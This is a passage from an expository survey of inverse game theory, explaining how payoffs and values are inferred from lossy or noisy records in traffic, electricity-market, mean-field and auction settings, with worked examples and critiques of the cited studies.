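The missing names also make the search for payoffs harder. If the observer knows that Alice takes the tunnel, the average of any two payoff pairs that fit the record also fits. If the observer has only the counter, the average may not fit. For example, the pairs $(a,b) = (30, 0)$ and $(0, 30)$ both fit, but their average, $(15, 15)$, does not, because both drivers would then take the tunnel and the counter would show two.

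### Matching the record and the incentives

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, classify such problems by whether the observer gets the equilibrium strategies themselves, "faithful" samples (complete histories of play generated by those strategies), or "non-faithful" samples (some function of each history). The tunnel counter gives non-faithful samples.

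When the observer knows the strategies $x^*$, Goktas and colleagues turn the inference into a contest. One side picks the payoff parameters $\theta$ that make the observed play look as rational as possible. The other looks for each player's most profitable deviation $y_i$:

$$\min_\theta \max_y \sum_i \left[u_i(y_i, x^*_{-i}; \theta) - u_i(x^*; \theta)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the sum of the players' regrets, and it is zero exactly when the observed play is an equilibrium under $\theta$. If each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy and each regret is convex in $\theta$, small alternating adjustments to $\theta$ and to the players' deviations find a solution in polynomial time. For games with many steps, Goktas and colleagues estimate the payoffs with a simulator and prove a similar polynomial-time result under further conditions. Halving the permitted error, however,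 multiplies their bound on the number of adjustments by about a thousand.

When the record is lossy, the observer has to guess the strategies $x$ as well as the payoffs. Goktas and colleagues call a pair that works a simulacrum, and search for it with a combined objective:

$$\min_{\theta,\, x} \max_y \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\,\|o - o^*\|^2 + \beta \sum_i \left[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}; \theta) - u_i(x; \theta)\right].$$

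Here $o^*$ is the actual record, $o$ is a record simulated from the guessed strategies, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. A good guess must reproduce the record and leave no player with a reason to deviate.

The guarantee for this objective is much weaker. Goktas and colleagues prove only that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, meaning a guess that no small adjustment noticeably improves. That guess may still match the record badly or give some player a reason to deviate. An algorithm is unlikely to guarantee the best solution in general, because the search includes finding a Nash equilibrium. The amount of data needed is manageable, since estimating the objective ten times as precisely takes about a hundred times as many records. But even a precisely estimated objective can have many solutions, as in the tunnel counter example.

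The first term can also lead to the wrong strategies when the record varies by chance. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin every morning, so the counter shows zero, one or two cars. If the observer guesses these strategies correctly, the expected squared difference between a simulated count and a real one is 1, because both vary. If the observer wrongly guesses that Alice always takes the tunnel and Bob never does, the simulated count is always one, and the expected squared difference falls to 0.5. Both guesses are equilibria, so the wrong one scores better on the objective. Goktas and colleagues' proof that the objective identifies the right solutions assumes that the true strategies give a mismatch of zero, which happens only if the record never varies. Comparing the average or the whole distribution of the counts would avoid the problem.

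### Synthetic markets and Spanish electricity prices

Goktas and colleagues first tested the simpler method, which requires known strategies, on 500 random examples of each of five economic games. Three of the games are markets, each with a different type of buyer, in which three buyers with limited budgets compete for two goods. Linear buyers treat the goods as substitutes, Leontief buyers want them in fixed proportions, and Cobb–Douglas buyers spend a fixed share of their budget on each. In the other two games, two firms compete by choosing either quantities (Cournot competition) or prices (Bertrand competition).

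| Game | Unknown | True values recovered | Average total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear market | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Leontief market | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Cobb–Douglas market | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Linear market | Budgets and tastes | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Leontief market | Budgets and tastes | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Cobb–Douglas market | Budgets and tastes | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Cournot competition | Production cost | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
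| Bertrand competition | Production cost | 78% | 0.0011 |

In the linear market with unknown tastes, the inferred values explained the observed trade almost perfectly but were right in only 12% of cases. Goktas and colleagues suggest this is because such markets can have several equilibrium allocations. Another, simpler obstacle is that doubling a linear buyer's taste for every good leaves her purchases unchanged.

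The recovery rates are probably too high, because the program stopped as soon as its estimate came within about 10% of the true values, which a real observer would not know. A search that passed close to the truth on its way to a different answer would therefore count as a success.

Goktas and colleagues tested the lossy method on real data from the Spanish electricity market, which included hourly prices and total demand but not the behaviour of individual buyers or sellers. In the model, resellers set prices for today's and tomorrow's electricity, and consumers decide how much of each to buy. The simulacrum's price forecasts had half the mean squared error of those from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past.

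That is encouraging for forecasting, but there are two reasons for caution. Goktas and colleagues reported the best result from five random seeds. According to the dates they give, they also trained the final models on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2018 to 2020, so 2018 appears in both. Nobody can check the inferred payoffs either, because the true payoffs in this market are unknown.

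### When the observed play is slightly off

Even when an observer sees every player's action, the observations may be inaccurate, or the players may not choose quite the best actions. The observed play is then not an equilibrium under the true payoffs, and assuming that it is can lead to badly wrong payoff estimates. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) propose choosing the payoffs that minimise the players' total regret, averaged over all observations. This "suboptimality loss" equals the inner maximum in Goktas and colleagues' first problem. Feik and colleagues' contribution is to show how it behaves when the data are noisy.

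They compare it with a common alternative, the inverse variational inequality, which uses only the slope of each player's payoff at the observed action. Suppose a firm can produce any quantity $q$ from 0 to 1 and earns $0.5q - 0.5q^2$, so its best choice is 0.5, but the observer records 0.55 because of a measurement error. At 0.55 the firm would earn only 0.00125 less than its maximum, and this difference is its regret. The slope there is −0.05, and the alternative treats this slope as constant down to zero, which gives a possible gain of $0.05 \times 0.55 = 0.0275$, or 22 times the true one.

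Feik and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the regret also limits how wrong the model's predictions can be:

$$\left(m - \tfrac{L}{2}\right) \|\hat x - x^*\|^2 \;\le\; \ell_{\text{sub}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{VI}} .$$

Here $\hat x$ is the observed play, $x^*$ the equilibrium that the model predicts, $\ell_{\text{sub}}$ the total regret and $\ell_{\text{VI}}$ the slope-based loss. The number $m$ measures how strongly the players' incentives together push play back towards equilibrium, and $L$ is an upper limit on how sharply any player's payoff curves. For the single firm, $m = L = 1$ and the left-hand side equals the regret of 0.00125. If $m$ is no larger than $L/2$, a small regret does not guarantee a good prediction. If every player's payoff is linear in her own action, the two losses are equal, so the new method has no advantage.

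The method is also fairly easy to compute, because it requires finding each player's best response to the others' recorded actions but not an equilibrium. When payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters, the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. However, the observer must fix the scale of the payoffs to exclude the zero reward.

Feik and colleagues tested both losses on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms sold to seven markets. Each firm could reach only some of the markets, and demand changed from one observation to the next. After training on 20 observations per game, the methods had to predict the equilibrium under 50 new demand conditions. Both predicted it nearly perfectly when there was almost no noise. Once the noise reached about 5% of the size of the equilibrium quantities, the slope-based method's error rose sharply, while the regret-based method's error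 grew slowly. With noisy data, more observations made the slope-based method worse and the regret-based method better.

Feik and colleagues attribute the failure to flattening, in which the slope-based method can reduce the apparent inconsistencies in noisy data by choosing payoffs that hardly change with the players' actions. Such payoffs fit the slopes but give little information about where the equilibrium is. The regret-based method handles this kind of noise well, at least when the model has the right form, as it did here. It does not help with the tunnel counter, because it needs a recorded action for every player, even if the record is inaccurate.

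### Drivers whose movements are only partly visible

Robotics researchers face both noise and gaps, because a self-driving car has to infer what other drivers want from whatever its sensors pick up. They usually model traffic as a dynamic game, in which each player plans a trajectory over the next few seconds. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, give the standard way of estimating the players' aims $\theta$ from incomplete readings $y$:

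$$\max_{\theta,\, x} \; p(y \mid x) \quad \text{such that } x \text{ is an equilibrium of the game with aims } \theta .$$

The observer considers only trajectories that would be an equilibrium for some $\theta$, and picks the one closest to the readings. The observer leaves missing readings out of this comparison and uses the equilibrium condition to infer the unobserved parts of the trajectory. Since the players respond to one another, Bob's braking can be evidence of where Alice is heading even while she is out of sight.

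*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to work by Lasse Peters and colleagues in 2023, which required only noisy, partial observations of the players' states. Peters and colleagues replaced the equilibrium requirement with its first-order conditions, which roughly require that no player can gain by slightly changing their own plan. In their version, each player commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start. That same year, Jingqi Li and colleagues extended the approach to feedback games, where players react to events as they happen.

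All these methods return a single best estimate, which Jain and colleagues show can be dangerous. In their main example, a robot car approaches a junction while an oncoming driver may go straight on or turn left across its path. Until the driver reaches the junction, both goals fit her movements about equally well, so the method's choice between them is practically arbitrary. In one simulated run, the method estimated that she would go straight, so the robot drove on and could not stop in time when she turned.

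Jain and colleagues instead estimate a posterior over the other driver's goal. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct them, with an unusual step in the middle:

1. The first network turns the recent observations into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and the program draws a sample from it.
2. The second network turns the sample into a possible goal for the other driver.
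3. A game solver computes the equilibrium trajectories for that goal.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that these trajectories resemble the observed ones, while keeping the distribution from the first step close to a standard bell curve.

The solver can use only goals that make sense in the game, so the second network has to learn goals rather than arbitrary codes. The training data do not need to include the drivers' true goals. Like other amortised methods, this one is slow to train (about 14 hours), but it can then draw 1,000 samples from the posterior in about seven milliseconds.

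The table shows how often the robot collided with a driver who turned left. Jain and colleagues count a run as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's goal.

| How the robot dealt with the other driver's goal | Other driver reaches junction first | Robot reaches junction first |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Used the most probable goal | 0.8% | 2.2% |
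| Maximum likelihood, random first guess | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| Maximum likelihood, first guess from learned prior | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| Drew a goal from the learned prior, ignoring behaviour | 17.8% | 7.6% |

Maximum likelihood did little better than ignoring the driver's behaviour. A single goal from the posterior was enough to avoid most collisions, so most of the improvement came from combining the prior with the observed movements. The conditions favoured the new method, since the simulated drivers played exactly the kind of game the model assumed, and their goals had the same distribution in training and testing.

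The networks can also use camera images. No simple formula describes how a driver's goal affects a photograph, so the program learns the connection by reconstructing image features and trajectories from the same sample. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so colour revealed the driver's plan as an indicator light would. When the other driver turned left and arrived first, using images reduced the collision rate from 1.57% to zero. In another test, cars could turn left but trucks could not, and the collision rate with left-turning cars fell from 1.73% to 0.58%. Each of these rates covers only part of a set of 500 runs, so the differences probably amount to a few collisions. Images had a clearer effect on comfort, because the robot swerved less when it could tell early that the other vehicle would go straight.

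Processing the data cannot recover a player's preferences when another player prevents her from showing them. Jain and colleagues simulated two cars on a single-lane road. If the driver behind wants to go faster than the car in front, she has to slow down, and her speed no longer shows how fast she would like to go. The method gave a narrow posterior over her preferred speed when she was free to choose her speed, and a broad one, close to the prior, when she was stuck. The broad posterior is right if the car in front is slower than anyone would want to drive. If that car is travelling at a moderate speed, following it closely shows that she doesn't want to go slower, since she would otherwise fall behind.

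### When players misjudge one another

The estimation methods above assume that the players know one another's aims and only the observer does not. Suppose instead that Alice wrongly believes Bob hates tunnels, and Bob wrongly believes the same about her. Each expects to have the tunnel alone, so both take it. They may do this even if they are indifferent between the tunnel and the bridge, but an observer who assumes that they know each other's tastes will conclude that each prefers a shared tunnel to an empty bridge, and so likes the tunnel enough to give up ten minutes for it.

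Khan and colleagues call the usual assumption level-1 inference and propose level-2 inference, in which the observer also estimates what each player thinks the others want. Their model of behaviour has three parts:

1. Each player works out an equilibrium using her own aims and her estimates of everyone else's.
2. She carries out her own part of it.
3. The observer sees only the combination of these parts, which need not be an equilibrium of any single game.

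If each player has one unknown aim, a game with ten players now has 100 unknowns instead of ten. The fitting problem also becomes non-convex, even in games with linear movement and quadratic costs. Khan and colleagues prove this with an example in which two sets of estimates have losses of 0.061 and 0.603, but the set halfway between them has a loss of 0.404, above the two losses' average of 0.332. A search can therefore get stuck at a poor solution.

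They also prove a lower bound on the error of level-1 inference, which depends on how much the players' views of the game differ. Level-1 inference is the special case of level-2 inference in which everyone's estimates agree, so the best level-2 solution always fits at least as well. A better fit from level-2 inference therefore does not by itself show that players have misjudged one another.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars heading for the same lane. When each driver knew where the other wanted to go, they changed lanes safely. In 64 simulations with different amounts of misjudgement, some drivers changed lanes aggressively, some got stuck side by side for a while, and some never completed the manoeuvre.

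Level-2 inference at first wrongly explained one such deadlock by inferring that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road. Once one of the drivers began to change lanes, it correctly inferred her mistaken belief about the other. It never fully recovered the other driver's belief, because that belief stopped affecting his behaviour as soon as the cars had separated. It did infer that he thought she preferred the other lane, a belief that level-1 inference cannot represent.

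### Populations and the mean field

A commuter driving through a tunnel is affected by how many other drivers are in it, not which ones. A model of a city with 100,000 commuters therefore doesn't need to include each driver's response to every other driver, which would be infeasible. A mean-field game describes such a population by its mean field $\mu_t$, where $\mu_t(s)$ is the share of members in state $s$ at time $t$. All members have the same reward function $r(s, a, \mu_t)$, which depends on their own state and action and on the mean field. Their transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t)$ may also depend on the mean field.

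Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, define an equilibrium by two conditions. First, the policy $\pi$ has to maximise a member's expected total reward, taking the mean field as given. Second, the mean field has to be the one that results when everybody follows that policy:

$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s) \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t).$$

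Suppose the tunnel takes $20 + 20x$ minutes when a share $x$ of drivers use it, and the bridge always takes 30. In equilibrium, half of the drivers use the tunnel and both roads take 30 minutes. If fewer used the tunnel, some bridge drivers would switch to it.

An earlier method for inferring rewards from population data treated the whole population as one agent. The agent's state is the distribution $\mu_t$, its action is the policy that everyone follows, and its reward is the population's average reward. The second equilibrium condition gives the transitions. The game becomes a single Markov decision process, to which the observer can apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

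Chen and colleagues show that this reduction is valid only for fully cooperative populations, in which every member wants to maximise the average reward. An optimal policy for the combined agent gives the best average result, which selfish members will generally not produce. In the commuting example, the average journey is shortest when only a quarter of the drivers use the tunnel. Their journey then takes 25 minutes, and the average over both roads is 28.75 minutes.

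An observer who uses the reduction anyway will infer that each driver dislikes the bridge by the equivalent of ten minutes, although the drivers are indifferent between the roads. This is because half of them use the tunnel, which would be best for the population only if they had that dislike. If the city then introduces a tunnel toll worth five minutes to each driver, the observer will predict that 37.5% of drivers will use the tunnel, but the actual share will fall to 25%.

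Chen and colleagues describe the best average outcome as a special kind of equilibrium, and state that the two coincide if there is only one equilibrium. The commuting example contradicts this. Its only equilibrium has half of the drivers in the tunnel, and the best average outcome is not an equilibrium, because drivers on the bridge could save five minutes by switching. This strengthens the case against the reduction, because the reduction can fail even when there is no doubt about which equilibrium the population will reach.

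The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose infers the reward of an individual member. Write $J(\mu, \pi)$ for the expected total reward of a member who follows $\pi$ when the mean field is $\mu$, and $(\mu^E, \pi^E)$ for the observed behaviour. The two approaches look for rewards that make different quantities as close to zero as possible:

$$\text{population level: } \max_{\mu, \pi} J(\mu, \pi) - J(\mu^E, \pi^E), \qquad \text{individual level: } \max_{\pi} J(\mu^E, \pi) - J(\mu^E, \pi^E).$$

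In the first, $\mu$ must be the mean field that $\pi$ produces, so changing the policy changes the traffic. In the second, the traffic stays fixed, and the difference is a single driver's regret. Chen and colleagues report that the individual-level method recovered rewards better than the older method in simulations with competing members, and matched it with fewer samples in cooperative ones.

### Using the distribution alone

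The individual-level method learns from trajectories of individual members. Population statistics are much easier to obtain, but they can omit the choices that matter most. For example, if two equally attractive cities each have half of the population, the distribution stays the same whether 1% or 30% of each city's residents move to the other every year. If residents are softmax-rational with a temperature of 1, a rate of 1% implies that moving reduces their reward by 4.6 units, while a rate of 30% implies a reduction of only 0.85. A census that only counts residents would give the same numbers in both cases, but a few people's address histories could reveal the difference.

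The older population-level method also needs more than the distribution, because its data include the policy that members follow. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, by Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), deals with populations like the two cities, whose distribution has settled down. It looks for the most random policy that keeps the observed distribution stable and produces the same feature totals as the observed members. A census could provide the distribution, but the features depend on actions, so the observer needs trajectories to estimate their totals. If the features depended only on where people are, the distribution would determine the totals, and matching them would add no further constraint.

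This method can represent a wider range of rewards than earlier ones, which mostly used a weighted sum of a few features chosen in advance. It instead scores a situation by its similarity to many others. In a simulated traffic game where drivers' preferences reversed depending on their state, Anahtarci and colleagues reduced the error in the recovered policy more than tenfold compared with a linear reward that had about as many parameters.

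An observer who has only totals can still use Goktas and colleagues' combined objective, which accepts any function of the history of play. In the Spanish test, it needed only prices and total demand. Applied to the two cities, it could return a moving cost of 4.6, 0.85 or anything in between, because all of these values match the census perfectly.

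## Inferring values from bids and from players who are still learning

The rules of an auction determine most of a bidder's payoff. The only unknown is usually the bidder's value, the most she would pay, as in Fu and colleagues' simulated auction. Economists have worked out how much of the bidding record can be missing if an observer uses the rules and a theory of bidding to infer bidders' values.

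### From a bid to a value

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Bidding her full value would leave her no profit, so she bids less, and how much less depends on the competition. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* that an observer can reverse this calculation to estimate bidders' values from their bids. The method needs only the bids and the number of bidders, and it doesn't assume that values follow a particular distribution.

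Let $G(b)$ be the share of bids that are at most $b$, and $g(b)$ the density of bids at $b$. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ against $n-1$ rivals wins if they all bid less, which happens with probability $G(b)^{n-1}$. Her expected profit is therefore $(v-b)\,G(b)^{n-1}$. At her best bid, a slightly higher or lower one would not improve this, so the derivative is zero, which gives

$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)} .$$

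The last term is the amount by which she bid below her value. The online textbook chapter *Structural Models of Auctions* explains that this amount is large where few bids fall close to hers and shrinks as the number of competitors grows. The observer can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the bids.

Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. The bids are then spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, so $G(b) = 2b$ and $g(b) = 2$. For a bid of 0.40, $G$ is 0.8, the last term is $0.8/2 = 0.40$, and the inferred value is 0.80, which is twice the bid, as it should be.

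This answer depends on the theory as much as on the data. If bidders bid their full values, and those values were spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the record would look the same, but a bid of 0.40 would mean a value of 0.40. The formula also assumes that bidders care only about their average profit. If they dislike risk and value a profit at its square root, the last term halves and the same bid implies a value of 0.60. No number of bids could show which of these accounts is right.

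### When only the winning bid survives

According to *Nonparametric Identification of First-Price Auction with Unobserved Competition* (2019), researchers may get only the winning bid from French timber auctions because the seller protects the bidders' anonymity. The summary function σ then returns only the highest bid.

In the two-bidder example, the winning bid is at most $b$ when both bids are, which has probability $G(b)^2$ if the bids are independent. If 64% of winning bids are at most 0.40, then $G(0.40) = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, as before. The density of winning bids is $2\,G(b)\,g(b)$, so if it is 3.2 at 0.40, then $g(0.40) = 2$ and the winner's value is again 0.80. An observer who sees only the winning bids, half of the total, loses only some statistical precision.

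Athey and Haile (2002), in *Identification of Standard Auction Models*, prove that this works for the simplest model of bidders in every standard auction format. Besides equilibrium, the model assumes that values are symmetric (all bidders draw them from the same distribution), independent (one bidder's value gives no information about another's) and private (a bidder knows what the item is worth to her, and nothing her rivals know would change that).

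The observer must know the number of bidders too. If $H$ and $h$ are the distribution and density of winning bids, the formula becomes

$$v = b + \frac{n}{n-1}\,\frac{H(b)}{h(b)} .$$

An observer who wrongly believed that there were three bidders would put the value at 0.70.

The independence assumption is harder to drop. Suppose that the two bidders always submit identical bids. If 64% of winning bids are at most 0.40, then so are 64% of all bids, not the 80% that independence would imply. An observer who sees only the winning bids cannot detect this pattern, though it would be obvious from both bids in each auction. Athey and Haile prove that when bidders' values may be positively related and even one bid is missing from each auction, the remaining bids do not determine the distribution of values without other information or further assumptions.

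An ascending auction ends when the second-to-last bidder drops out, so the bids never reveal how high the winner would have gone. Other records, such as the winner's identity, can help. Comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders also tests the model. If people's values don't depend on how many rivals turn up, auctions with two bidders and auctions with three should imply the same distribution of values. A mismatch would show that something in the model is wrong.

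### Bounds from two weak assumptions

In the standard theory of ascending auctions, each bidder holds down a button while the price rises smoothly and releases it when the price reaches her value. At most real auctions, people call out bids when they like, raise the price in jumps, and may never bid if others push the price up quickly, so a person's last bid may be far below her value.

Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, therefore assume only that bidders never bid more than their value and never let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. Suppose a painting sells for £70, bids must rise by at least £5, and one losing bidder stopped at £30. Her value is at least £30, since she bid that much, and at most £75, since she would otherwise have bid again. The winner's value is at least £70, and the assumptions give no upper limit for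 it.

Many auctions together give bounds on the distribution of values. Haile and Tamer keep symmetry, independence and private values, so they weaken the theory of bidding but not the assumptions about who the bidders are. With two bidders and a negligible minimum increment, the lower of the two values must lie between the losing bid and the winning bid. Let $F(v)$ be the share of people whose value is at most $v$. The lower of two independent values is at most $v$ with probability $1-(1-F(v))^2$, so

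$$W(v) \;\le\; 1-(1-F(v))^2 \;\le\; L(v),$$

where $W(v)$ and $L(v)$ are the shares of winning and losing bids that are at most $v$. If 84% of winning bids and 91% of losing bids are at most £80, then between 60% and 70% of people value the item at £80 or less. With more bidders, each position in the ranking of bids gives its own upper limit on $F$, and Haile and Tamer use the tightest.

If the button theory is true, the auction stops at the price where the loser drops out. The winning and losing bids are then equal, and the two bounds meet. So if the stronger assumptions hold, an observer who relies only on the weaker ones loses nothing, at least with unlimited data.

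How much the bounds reveal in other cases depends on the gap between the bids. Haile and Tamer applied their method to US Forest Service timber auctions and report that the bounds can be very tight. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, object that the bounds are often very wide. Both can be right. If winners tend to bid well above the last losing bid, so that 99% of losing bids, rather than 91%, are at most £80, the upper bound in the example rises from 70% to 90%.

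Haile and Tamer's second assumption, though weak, can fail when items are sold one after another. Someone who would pay £100 for a camera may let another bidder have it for £90 because she expects to get the next one for £80. Haile and Tamer's reasoning would wrongly limit her value to about £90. In *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions*, Kim, Kim and Pal (2026) replace this assumption with one that accounts for what a bidder gives up by winning now instead of waiting. They still obtain bounds, without working out an equilibrium for the whole series of auctions.

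*Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, 2021) keeps the equilibrium assumption but assumes little about what bidders know when they bid. It looks for every distribution of values that could have produced the recorded bids, using a version of correlated equilibrium, the concept illustrated by the radio announcement that coordinated Alice and Bob.

### Values that leave little regret

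Search engines auction advertising space every time somebody searches. An advertiser bids an amount per click, and higher bids generally win more prominent positions, which attract more clicks. When somebody clicks, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Competitors come and go and bids change by the hour, so the advertisers probably never reach an equilibrium.

Nekipelov and colleagues assume instead that advertisers learn well enough to have little regret. Regret here compares what an advertiser earned over a whole period with what the best single bid would have earned if the advertiser had kept to it throughout. For any alternative bid $b'$, let $\Delta P(b')$ be the change in the average number of clicks and $\Delta C(b')$ the change in the average cost. If a click is worth $v$ and the regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then

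$$v\,\Delta P(b') \;\le\; \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } b' .$$

The higher bids a player could have made put an upper limit on the value of a click, and the lower bids put a lower limit on it. Suppose a florist gets 10 clicks an hour for a total of £8. A lower bid would have brought 6 clicks for £3, so the florist paid £5 for the other four, and each must have been worth at least £1.25. A higher bid would have brought 12 clicks for £12. The florist passed up two more clicks for £4, so a click is worth at most £2. If we allow for a regret of £1 an hour, the range widens to between £1 and £2.50.

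Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. A second florist also gets 10 clicks for £8, but a lower steady bid would have brought 8 clicks for £4, and a higher one 14 clicks for £14. With zero regret, the lower bid implies a value of at least £2 per click, but the higher one implies at most £1.50. A value fits only if we allow a regret of at least about £0.67 an hour, and at that level the value is about £1.67. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs of value and regret that fit the observations the rationalizable set. It resembles a feasible reward set, with the size of the player's mistakes as an extra unknown.

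Nekipelov and colleagues prove that, without assuming equilibrium, the error in the estimated set shrinks almost as fast as the error of an equilibrium-based method. The rates differ by a factor of $(\log N)^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of sampled auctions, or about 2.4 for a million auctions. But the observer must know what every alternative bid would have won and cost. The search engine can compute this from its own records, but an outsider who saw only one advertiser's bids could not.

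Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertisers who changed their bids frequently. For each advertisement, they picked the value that gave the smallest regret relative to the advertiser's profit. Regret was practically zero for almost 30% of the advertisements in an account and spread fairly evenly up to about 40% for the rest. Average bids were about 60% of the inferred values. They suggest that advertisements with high regret belonged to advertisers who were still learning. That is plausible, but a value that changed during the week would also look like regret, and nobody outside these companies knew the true values.

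### Tests on people with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check the method because they had assigned the values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people played in groups of five, each acting as an advertiser in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Each player was randomly assigned a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Half of the groups used the search engines' payment rule, the generalised second-price auction (GSP). The others used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), under which the best strategy is to bid one's value. Some players knew their value from the start, and others had to work it out from their earnings.

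The players changed their bids more and more often, even when they knew their value and the best strategy was to bid it. Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session as practice and estimated the values from the remaining 750 auctions. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) as a percentage of the true value.

| Payment rule | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.37% |
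| VCG | Average bid | 23.38% |
| GSP | Smallest regret | 25.51% |
| GSP | Best response to the distribution of rivals' bids | 28.94% |
| GSP | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.60% |

Only the difference between the smallest-regret method and the last row is statistically significant. In the GSP auctions, only 13.3% of the observed sets of bids satisfied the equilibrium inequalities, so the last method had to adjust the bids to use the rest. The regret-based method did at least as well with weaker assumptions, and the same procedure worked for both payment rules. But an error of about a quarter is large, since a value of 33 would be estimated as 25 or 41.

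The errors were also larger for players with low values. Players with the highest value earned less than 6% below what the best fixed bid would have earned them. Those with the lowest value earned less than half of what they could have, mainly because they bid too much. Nisan and Noti suspect that these players grew frustrated with losing and kept trying to win. Values were assigned at random, so the players' characters or education can't explain the difference. The overbidding led every method to estimate too high a value, and in the VCG auctions the typical error was about 40% for the lowest values and 13% for the highest.

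In the GSP auctions, the regret-based method overestimated the lowest values by 37% on average. Dividing by 1.37 would correct this, but Nisan and Noti could calculate that factor only because they knew the true values. Averaging over all candidate values, with more weight on those with less regret, significantly reduced the errors compared with picking the one with the least regret, and did so without using the true values.

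A larger test used a more complicated market. In a continuous double auction, several buyers and sellers post and revise offers, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. A buyer has to decide whether to accept today's price or hold out for a better one. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, used records of more than 9,000 such markets in which an experimenter had assigned each participant's values. Their method has three steps:

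1. Train a neural network on the recorded offers, so that it can simulate the other traders.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train a buyer in the simulated market to bid well for any value it might have.
3. Find the values under which this trained buyer would have been most likely to make the real buyers' bids.

This is the simulation approach from earlier, applied to a market full of people. The trained buyer also has an attitude to risk, described by a parameter $\gamma$, and maximises

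$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\gamma R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\gamma}{2}\operatorname{Var}[R],$$

where $R$ is its total profit. A positive $\gamma$ means that it dislikes risk, and a negative one that it seeks risk. Qian and Yu repeat the last two steps for different values of $\gamma$ and look for the one that best explains the bids.

The average error was 22.6, compared with 56.6 for the best of eight other methods, though several of those came from quite different problems. The assumed attitude to risk mattered a great deal, because a cautious buyer bids close to her value to make sure of a purchase, while a risk-seeking buyer bids further below it in the hope of a bargain. In Qian and Yu's example, a cautious buyer with a value of 100 and a risk-seeking one with a value of 200 might both bid 90. When they assumed caution, the method systematically underestimated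 the values. A risk-seeking model fitted these buyers better, but it uses the same $\gamma$ for every buyer, so its estimates will be wrong for anyone whose attitude to risk is unusual.

### What a learner's choices reveal

The regret-based methods allow for learning as a source of error. Learning can also provide evidence about a player's values, because a player who is still adjusting tends to face more varied situations and try more actions than one who has settled into a routine.

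Changing prices are the simplest example. Suppose the tunnel toll varies from day to day, and Alice usually takes the tunnel when it costs £2 or less and the bridge when it costs £3 or more. The tunnel is then worth between £2 and £3 more to her than the bridge. If the toll had always been £1, we would know only that the difference was at least £1. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues turn this idea into a method for predicting choices in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019). They keep every set of values that fits the agent's past choices, allowing for a limited total regret, and predict the option that is best under the largest share of them. They prove that an observer who followed these predictions would also have little regret, even without seeing what the agent earned. The observer must know the limit on the agent's regret, and each option's average value must stay the same.

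Low regret alone doesn't guarantee that the observer learns much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a learner who always picks the same action. This learner has no regret whether that action is the only one worth anything or all the actions are equally good. An observer can find a good action by copying the learner's latest choice, but cannot tell how much worse the others are.

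They get a much stronger result for a softmax-rational learner whose estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. The observer counts how often the learner chooses each action and takes logarithms, as with any softmax-rational agent. Suppose one action is worth 1 unit more than another and the temperature is 1. A fully informed agent would choose the better action 73% of the time. If the learner chose at random for the first 100 of 1,000 choices, it would choose the better action 71% of the time overall, and the observer would infer a difference of 0.89. After 10,000 choices, the same early period would lower the estimate only to 0.99.

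The observer needs to know the softmax temperature, and the differences come from the softmax noise, which continues after learning ends. In this model, the learning period is only a nuisance that fades with time. To get information from the learning itself, the observer needs a theory of how each experience changes the next choice.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume one such theory for a single agent. Their agent uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy after each action in proportion to the reward received:

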